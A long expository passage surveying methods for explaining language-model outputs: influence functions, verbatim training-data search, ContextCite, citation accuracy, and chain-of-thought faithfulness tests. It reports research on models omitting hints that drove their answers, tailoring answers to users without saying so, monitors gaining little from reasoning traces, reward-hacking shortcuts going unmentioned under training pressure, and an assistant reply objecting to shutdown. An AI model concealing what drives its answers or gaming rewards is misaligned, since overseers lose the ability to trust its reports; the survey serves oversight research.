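Some comparisons measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, report that their new method far outperforms integrated gradients and SHAP on sentiment, hate speech and fake news. They used GPT-4.1's ranking of the words that ought to matter for each label as the correct answer. Two human annotators ranked the words in a sample of the texts and largely agreed with it. But the attribution methods were explaining other models, which Joshi and colleagues had trained for the tasks, and both GPT-4.1's and the annotators' rankings were made without information about how those models worked. If one of those models had learned to recognise fake headlines by an incidental pattern in their punctuation, a method that correctly showed this would have scored lower.

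## Showing the examples and sources behind an output

Word scores explain an output using only the text that the model received, while other explanations show the reader other texts. If a chatbot with web search states that a bridge opened in 1923, someone checking the answer might want to see similar past questions, the training texts from which the model learned about the bridge, or the web pages retrieved for the answer. These may be entirely different texts, and finding each kind takes a different method.

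### Similar past cases

The usual way to find similar cases is a nearest-neighbour search. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and picks the few stored texts whose lists are closest to the new text's list. For a suspicious message, a spam filter might show two old spam messages with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a genuine newsletter with 0.4. If the filter is a nearest-neighbour classifier, it adds up the similarities for each label, and spam gets 1.7 out of 2.1, or 81 per cent of the vote. The examples are then a faithful explanation, because the filter based its decision only on them.

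Most classifiers are now neural networks, which do not use stored examples when they make a prediction. An engineer can still find a text's nearest neighbours afterwards by comparing the network's internal representations, but this shows only that the network represents the texts similarly, not why. For example, two messages may both mention a lottery, and a reader will assume that the network matched them for that reason when it actually matched them on their formatting.

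A language model can also consult stored cases. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, describe a design called KNN-LM, which stores a representation of the text before each token in a collection, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored passages most like the current text and mixes their votes with the network's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ · p_neighbours(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_network(y | x)

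When λ is 0.25, a token that gets a probability of 0.8 from the neighbours and 0.4 from the network has a final probability of 0.5. The neighbours account for 0.2 of that, and anyone can look up which passages they came from. The other 0.3 comes from the network, and it is much harder to trace that share to particular training texts.

### Estimating the influence of a training text

The direct way to find out whether a training text affected an output is to remove the text, train the model again and compare the outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact answers require this retraining, which is impractical to do for each of several billion texts. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

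Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its N training texts. Now give one text z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift slightly, and the rate of the shift is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying by the gradient of some output f, such as the log-probability of an answer, gives the influence of z on that output:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

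Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in parameter space that would most increase the loss on z, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves little, one text can move the parameters a long way, because doing so barely raises the average loss on the other texts.

A model with one parameter illustrates the calculation. It predicts the same number θ every time, its loss on a value z is ½(z − θ)², and its training data are 2, 4 and 6. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. For a new value of 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence on θ is +6. Adding one example to three corresponds to ε = 1/3, so the predicted shift is 6 × 1/3 = 2, from 4 to 6. Retraining on all four values gives 5.5. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size, but it is too large because it assumes that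 θ shifts in proportion to ε, while the true shift grows more slowly.

For a language model, the matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too large to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. One of their test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a piece of fiction in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many texts, so a list of the top few leaves out much of what shaped the output.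 The researchers were also able to search only a fraction of the training data.

The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Developers of large networks usually stop training earlier, and many different sets would work equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They interpret the scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the trained model would shift if someone improved its predictions on z while keeping it close to its present state. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in parameters may not change behaviour correspondingly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further work in which the estimates only weakly matched the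 effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the texts that state a fact. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia, then a second without any sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they removed sentences that mentioned either one. The first model could recall 261 facts that the second could not, which is good evidence that it had learned them from the missing sentences. They then ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong one. Even with the best of three methods, only 26 per cent of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact, and the figure was 35 per cent on another training corpus. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86 per cent for sentences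 such as "There are few cars".

With the method that was most consistent overall, about two-thirds of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts named only one half of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This may not be entirely a failure of the method. A model can get a question about capitals right because the name Paris appears very often in its training data, and in that case sentences that merely mention Paris did help produce the answer, although they give little help to a reader who wants the source of the fact. The retraining results also suggest that a model can learn a fact from sentences that don't state it. The original model got roughly 660 of the Wikipedia-supported facts right, and only 261 of those were lost when the sentences stating them were removed, although the filter may have missed some mentions. These models are tiny by current standards,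 and larger ones may behave differently.

### Matching an output word for word

A simpler method ignores the model and searches its training data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool relies on an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each reply, it takes these steps:

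1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that occur verbatim in the training data, without running across sentence boundaries.
2. Keep the ones made up of the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents by how many words, especially rare ones, they share with the whole conversation.

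The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of typical length. When GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

In one example, the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the phrase and links to pages that contain it, so the user can check where the claim appears and whether the website is reliable. This is useful for fact-checking, but it does not show that any of those pages caused the output. The search does not use the model's parameters and would return the same pages if a person had typed the sentence. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that phrase it differently, and it might have written the same sentence even if the matching pages had not existed. A matching page may not support the claim either, since it could be a list of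 common myths. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

A missing match is also weak evidence, because a model can reproduce the substance of a text in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many files shared. In passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse at ranking the true source than the method it was compared with.

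### Which supplied documents the answer drew on

Documents in the prompt are easier to test than training texts, because an experimenter can delete them and run the model again in seconds. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call tracing an output to these documents "context attribution". Their method, *ContextCite*, applies LIME's approach to whole sentences. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, repeats this a few dozen times, and fits a linear formula to the probability that the model still assigns to its original answer.

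Suppose the documents contain these three sentences about the bridge:

- A: Work on the bridge began in 1923.
- B: The bridge opened to traffic in 1931.
- C: The bridge is 200 metres long.

The model wrongly answers that the bridge opened in 1923. The source text has only three sentences, so it has eight possible versions. The (invented) results are below.

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
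|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| A, C | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| A | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| B, C | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| B | 0.02 | −4.0 |
| C | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| None | 0.05 | −3.0 |

ContextCite works with log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a straight-line formula can. If vⱼ is 1 when sentence j is present and 0 when it is not, and g(v) is the log-odds, the method chooses a constant b and weights w that minimise

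(1/2n) Σ [g(v) − b − Σ wⱼvⱼ]² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

over the n versions it tried. The last term penalises large weights and sets small ones to zero. Without it, the weights here would be 4.0 for A, −1.0 for B and 0.1 for C. With λ = 0.05, they become 3.8, −0.8 and 0. Sentence A produced the answer, B made it less likely, and C drops out.

The penalty matters more when there are many sentences, since most of them are usually irrelevant to any one statement. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed attention, gradients, textual similarity and one-at-a-time deletion at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. It also ranked planted instructions, such as a hidden order to ignore the question,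 as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

Random deletion also works better than one-at-a-time deletion when two sentences state the same fact. Deleting either one alone changes little, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score near zero. ContextCite deletes both in about a quarter of its runs, so it detects that they matter. Its formula still cannot represent that either sentence alone would have been enough.

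### Producing a statement and supporting it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it. In the bridge example, sentence A caused the answer but does not support it, because the model treated the start of work as the opening. A tool that looked for supporting text would find none and might flag B as contradicting the answer, but it would not show that the mistake came from A.

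It is just as common for a document to support an answer without affecting it. A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" whatever documents it receives. If one of them states that Paris is the capital, it supports the answer, but deleting it would not change the answer. That document is enough for a reader checking the answer, but a developer trying to fix a wrong answer needs the text that produced it.

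Identifying the sentences that influenced a statement can also help people check it, because there is reason to doubt a statement that those sentences do not support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that had most influenced each of its answers and asked it whether they were enough to conclude that the answer was correct. The model recognised its own errors substantially better this way than when it reread all the documents.

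ContextCite scores whole sentences and needs the model's probabilities. Two later methods each address one of these limits, but each has drawbacks. TokenShapley, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, scores single words in the documents, so a user can ask about one date or name in a longer sentence. It stores every word of the documents with a representation of the text before it, as KNN-LM does. It then computes each word's Shapley value, which measures how much the word contributes to a nearest-neighbour vote for the word in the answer. The nearest-neighbour design allows an exact calculation in about N² steps for N words, instead of 2ᴺ. On two benchmarks, its accuracy was 11 to 23 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. But the scores explain the vote, which only imitates the language model. A word can also get a positive score only if it is identical to the one in the answer, so "nineteen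 thirty-one" in a document gets no credit for "1931" in the answer.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a chatbot's text. The researchers collect many of its prompts and replies and train a small network to tell real pairings from mismatched ones. They then use that network to train another to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the reply. After training, the tool doesn't need access to the chatbot. In 75 per cent of cases, when tested on GPT-4o mini's replies to everyday questions, its top choice was among the sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest. This tests plausibility, because Gemini also judged from the text alone. The researchers describe their method as observational rather than causal. It learns which sentences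 tend to go together, and in the bridge example it could easily choose B, which is about the opening, over A.

### Inline citations and their accuracy

The links in a chatbot's answer don't usually come from any of these methods. In a typical system, a search engine retrieves pages, a program inserts numbered passages from them into the prompt, and the model, which developers have trained or prompted to cite passages, includes the numbers in its answer. The model predicts a citation number in the same way as any other token, so the number is not a record of what the model used. Other systems write the answer first and then search for pages that match it. In both cases, the citations are meant to support the statements in the answer, and researchers evaluate them by whether they do.

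A citation can fail because the page does not exist or does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that tests of whether a source supports a claim often do not check separately for invented addresses. To measure support, researchers split an answer into single claims and have a model compare each one with the text of the cited pages. Before relying on the model, they check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

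Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked whether cited pages supported the claims in the summaries that Google places above its search results. They collected Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0 per cent of the claims, including 4.4 per cent that they supported only in vaguer terms. Another 7.0 per cent, such as a claim that a certain website sold tickets for the Coachella festival, did not appear in the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7 per cent of the claims and disagreed with one another on 1.4 per cent. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

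In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got a much worse result. Their classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1 per cent of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 45 to 69. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 per cent of all statements.

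Some of the gap comes from the questions. More than a third of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about sport, while the health questions had a median length of 31 words and often needed several pieces of advice. The way of checking also matters. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews, using the same classifier, that found 67 per cent supported, still far below 89 per cent. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page that the Overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it was wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims in chatbot answers were supported by a different cited page from the one attached to them, and others by search results that the answer never cited.

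Agnoli and colleagues also scored the health Overviews against criteria written by physicians. An Overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its citations supported it, and Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest (40.4 against 39.2 per cent). The model may have answered mainly from what it learned in training, or Google's system may have attached the citations afterwards. The data don't show which. Finding out would require removing the pages and checking whether the answers changed, as ContextCite does, but outsiders cannot do that with Google's system. Whatever the explanation, people trust answers more when they include citations.

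Results for deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, vary as widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark on which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality, but this measures how well it met a set of criteria, not the share of its citations that were correct. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that earlier work found hallucinated citation rates of 11 to 57 per cent across commercial models. In its own test of 14 models, more searching made citations less factually accurate, while simpler measures of their quality stayed stable. A reader who confirms only that a link works and leads to a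 page on the right topic has therefore done little to check the citation.

The design of these agents may contribute to such errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes Nvidia's AI-Q, in which one agent condenses search results into notes with numbered citations and a second writes the report from those notes, so the second agent works from summaries of the pages it links to.

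## Explanations that models write about their own answers

Tracing an answer to its sources takes special tools or access that most people don't have, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, is the easiest kind of explanation to get and usually the easiest to read. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process checks it against the computation that produced the answer.

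A model can also write its reasoning first, as a chain of thought. The order makes a difference. Call the question x, the answer y and the later explanation e. If the model answers first, the probability of the whole text is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The answer exists before the first word of the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. If the model writes a chain of thought c first, the probability is

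p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Now the answer depends on c, so the reasoning can be part of its cause. But the second factor also contains x, so something in the question can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning. It can also affect the reasoning itself. A model that is already likely to choose option C before it writes any reasoning may produce arguments that lead to C and leave out whatever made C likely. The newest commercial models show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text, and the summary can also leave out a cause.

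Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model has no access to information about how it makes its predictions. Asking for an explanation can change the decision the model is supposed to explain. And models tend to agree with their users and to hallucinate, which produces coherent but misleading reasons. Researchers found, for example, that a model described the schoolbook method of addition when it had computed the sum another way. None of this proves that a particular explanation is wrong, so researchers have had to find ways to check individual explanations.

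### The hint test

The most common check plants a cause and looks for it in the explanation:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to another option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the case if the answer changes to C. Apart from random variation between runs, the cue must have made the difference.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

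If the cue changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of the explanations for those 30 answers mention it, the score is 40 per cent. The other 18 explanations give another reason for choosing C. That reason may be good, but it was not enough to make the model choose C without the cue. The test needs no access to the network's internals, so it also works on commercial chatbots that display their reasoning.

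Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their chains of thought did not mention it. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them, and checked whether the answers changed. If cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes doesn't change the answer, the reasoning contributed little to it. The results varied a great deal from task to task, so a chain of thought may determine the answer to some kinds of question but have little effect on others.

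Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two of these models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning modestly raised the rate at which hints were mentioned, and then the improvement levelled off.

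Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs across the 12 models. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. It was 53.9 per cent for those that quoted a professor. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

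These percentages depend heavily on who or what decides whether an explanation "acknowledges" a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. On the professor hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one acknowledges hints more often than the other.

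Which text the reader sees also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words such as "professor" or "leaked" in 10,506 cases where the same models had chosen the hinted wrong answer.

| Where a hint-related word appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
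| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in Young's other study, used such words in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5 per cent of its cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none in its 819 answers. Someone who reads only the answer sees an apparently independent argument for the wrong option. Models left hints about unauthorised or leaked information out of their answers more often than they left out a professor's opinion. Young suggests that training on final answers may teach models to omit what would look suspicious there.

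The word search is crude, however. Its list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in an explanation for other reasons, and reasoning that mentions the professor may go on to dismiss the professor's view. The search also misses paraphrases.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They used a stricter criterion, checking whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their cues were also more like those an assistant encounters in real use. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue could appear in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as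 the results of a search of the user's email. It could be a plain summary of the user's views or raw messages from which the model had to infer them.

Gema and colleagues combine two rates. One is the share of answers that match the user's preference, F. The other is V, the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states the decision to tailor. The share of all answers that match without such a statement is

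U = F × (1 − V)

If half of the answers match and the reasoning states the decision in 40 per cent of those, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. A low V matters less if few answers match, as happened with the OLMo models when the cue came from a tool.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The models could generally read the cues. When asked directly which side a text pointed to, each of the 11 models given this extra test was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

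Telling models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference in U between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring to user messages increased. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

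The team then had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, estimate from the exchanges how far each answer had been tailored. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the chain of thought to the rest of the exchange improved the score by at most 0.019, and for cues from tools the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained slightly more. The chain of thought therefore gave a capable monitor almost no information about tailoring beyond what was already in the context and the answer.

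The acknowledgement rates may still understate how often models acknowledge tailoring their answers. The scenarios have only two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by coincidence, with no tailoring to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but a model that gives one neutral answer might not give another. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged the same texts in place of Claude Haiku 4.5, it found more statements of tailoring for every model, but the main patterns were the same.

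### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any short prose account has to leave most of it out. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and for some models more than half did. Allowing models to reason at greater length raised mentions of the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. For instance, a hint pointing to C might lead the model to write an argument for C, which might then produce the answer.

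They are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the explanation false, but their distinction does little to help someone who is trying to judge an answer. If a model chose C because a professor had suggested it, an explanation that covers only the chemistry omits the one fact that would have made the reader suspicious, even if the model did work through the chemistry. The suggestion that token limits cause many of the omissions also fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that the reasoning was longer when it left out the hint.

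Another objection is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test without them. Models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The likely cause is a preference for one of the two words, which did not appear in the arguments. The rate reached 13 per cent for one production model but was only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. In Anthropic's test, the same two models mentioned hints only 39 and 25 per cent of the time. The figures are compatible because the two tests measure different things. The hint test counts only cases in which a hidden cause is known to have affected the answer, while contradictory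 pairs of answers show how often one particular hidden cause arises naturally, and a rare cause can still go unmentioned almost every time it arises.

How often a model acknowledges a hint may depend as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model's score on one kind of hint is therefore poor evidence of how it would score on another.

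### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability, the other main approach, measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. The predictor, a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related one, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation gives a patient's age as the main reason for a diagnosis of heart disease, the predictor should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

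Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this approach will last longer than tests that look for failures. As models improve, they follow fewer misleading hints and contradict themselves less, which leaves those tests with fewer cases to score. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement in prediction as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

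A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, the explanation has removed 8 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 27 per cent. A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

The team tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Six were tables of real cases, such as patients with suspected heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. The team paired each tabular question with a related question about another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible patients that random edits can produce. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions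 and five language models as predictors.

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The conclusion was the same when predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Larger Qwen models wrote more informative explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

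Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help simply because they list sensible reasons for an answer, whichever model wrote them. They compared each model's explanations with those written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers attribute this to privileged self-knowledge, which is information about itself that a model has and an outside observer lacks.

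The comparison is good evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model, and it counts against the strongest form of the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models lack access to their own processes. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a model that has learned to associate heart disease strongly with age will tend both to diagnose by age and to write about age, without having to observe itself doing either. Whether the model introspects hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict it, unless the association that drives an answer is one the model has not also learned to write about.

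Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, so the men died both times, which the principle cannot explain. But Mayne and colleagues did not find that models generally hid social bias in this way. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the related question changed the person's education, while changing sex, race or age made no difference. Models seemed to have most trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task.

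### Predictions by people

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human predictors. The study used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and seven sets of related questions. Three language models each wrote one set. The other four came from controlled changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern how much speakers say and how truthful, relevant and clear they are. One change turned "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Another replaced a key term with a related one, a third challenged an assumption in the question, and the fourth added a relevant fact.

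People worked through 50 questions answered by GPT-4, each with seven related questions. They were told to predict what the "robot" would answer, whether or not they thought the answer was correct. They rated their confidence and wrote their reasons, then saw the robot's explanation and predicted again. The explanations improved accuracy for both the people and two language models that served as judges. People's written reasons also suggested that they had used the explanations to make their predictions.

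How much the judges improved depended on the judge and the type of related question. Averaged across explanations from three models, the weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 0.30 with a chain of thought and 0.32 with an explanation requested afterwards. The stronger judge gained about half as much, 0.15 and 0.16, because it already predicted fairly well without explanations. On questions with an added fact, for example, the stronger judge scored 0.627 before seeing any explanation, compared with 0.405 for the weaker one.

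A score of 0.405 on yes-or-no questions is worse than random guessing, probably because the judges could decline to guess and the overall score counted this as a failure. Explanations may therefore have raised the score partly by making the judges more willing to guess, which would help explain why the gains were so much larger than those that Mayne and colleagues measured. The subject matter may also have contributed. An explanation of why Aristotle had no laptop will probably mention when he lived, and a judge can use that fact to answer many related questions without learning anything about how the model reasons.

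The two kinds of explanation were almost equally useful for prediction, and those written after the answer did at least as well as chains of thought. Since an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it, usefulness for prediction is not evidence that a text helped produce the answer.

### Useful on average, silent about a decisive cause

The hint tests suggest that models often omit what changed an answer, while the simulatability studies suggest that their explanations are informative. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose a model assesses heart disease from chest pain and age, but also follows any diagnosis that a referring doctor has written in the notes. Its explanations always mention pain and age and never the doctor. A predictor then works through 100 pairs of patients, with these invented results:

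| What differs between the patients | Pairs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or age | 90 | 63 | 76 |
| The doctor's note | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 77 |

The normalised gain is 9/32, or 28 per cent, which would be good compared with the 18 models. Yet the explanations mislead the predictor in nearly every case where the doctor's note matters, and the model would score zero on a hint test that used such notes. If the notes were the same within every pair, the gain would be even higher. The choice of related questions therefore determines which omissions a simulatability study can detect. The six tables that Mayne and colleagues used contain ordinary facts about patients, employees and customers, with no column for a suggested answer.

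Average gains are most relevant to someone who wants to know how a model usually behaves, such as a hospital choosing between two systems. A person judging a single answer cannot tell whether its explanation is among the misleading 5 to 15 per cent. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments that people can evaluate, instead of as accounts of how the model decided. A doctor who can check such an argument against test results can safely act on it even if the explanation is unfaithful. Their warning that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation applies much better to readers who have nothing to check the argument against.

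### When training acts on the reasoning

All these tests examine models as their developers trained them, but training can change what a model writes about itself. During reinforcement learning, a model may find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the task's tests but does not solve the problem. If the model mentions the shortcut in its chain of thought, a developer may be tempted to penalise it for doing so.

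Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing training run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of its solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the reasoning appeared to improve. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.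 The analysed run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere.

Models can also learn to use shortcuts without mentioning them, even when nobody penalises their reasoning. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result in arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. With four changes to the training procedure, it mentioned them substantially more often.

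## Explanations taken from a model's internal features

A model's written account of its reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, so researchers also try to examine its computation directly. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Its written explanation described the schoolbook method of addition, but the model had computed the sum another way.

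A Transformer has attention layers and layers of neurons, which are simple units that each output one number. Its activations are the lists of numbers that these layers compute for each token. Neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If each neuron instead stood for one concept, such as a sum ending in 5, researchers could read the activations directly.

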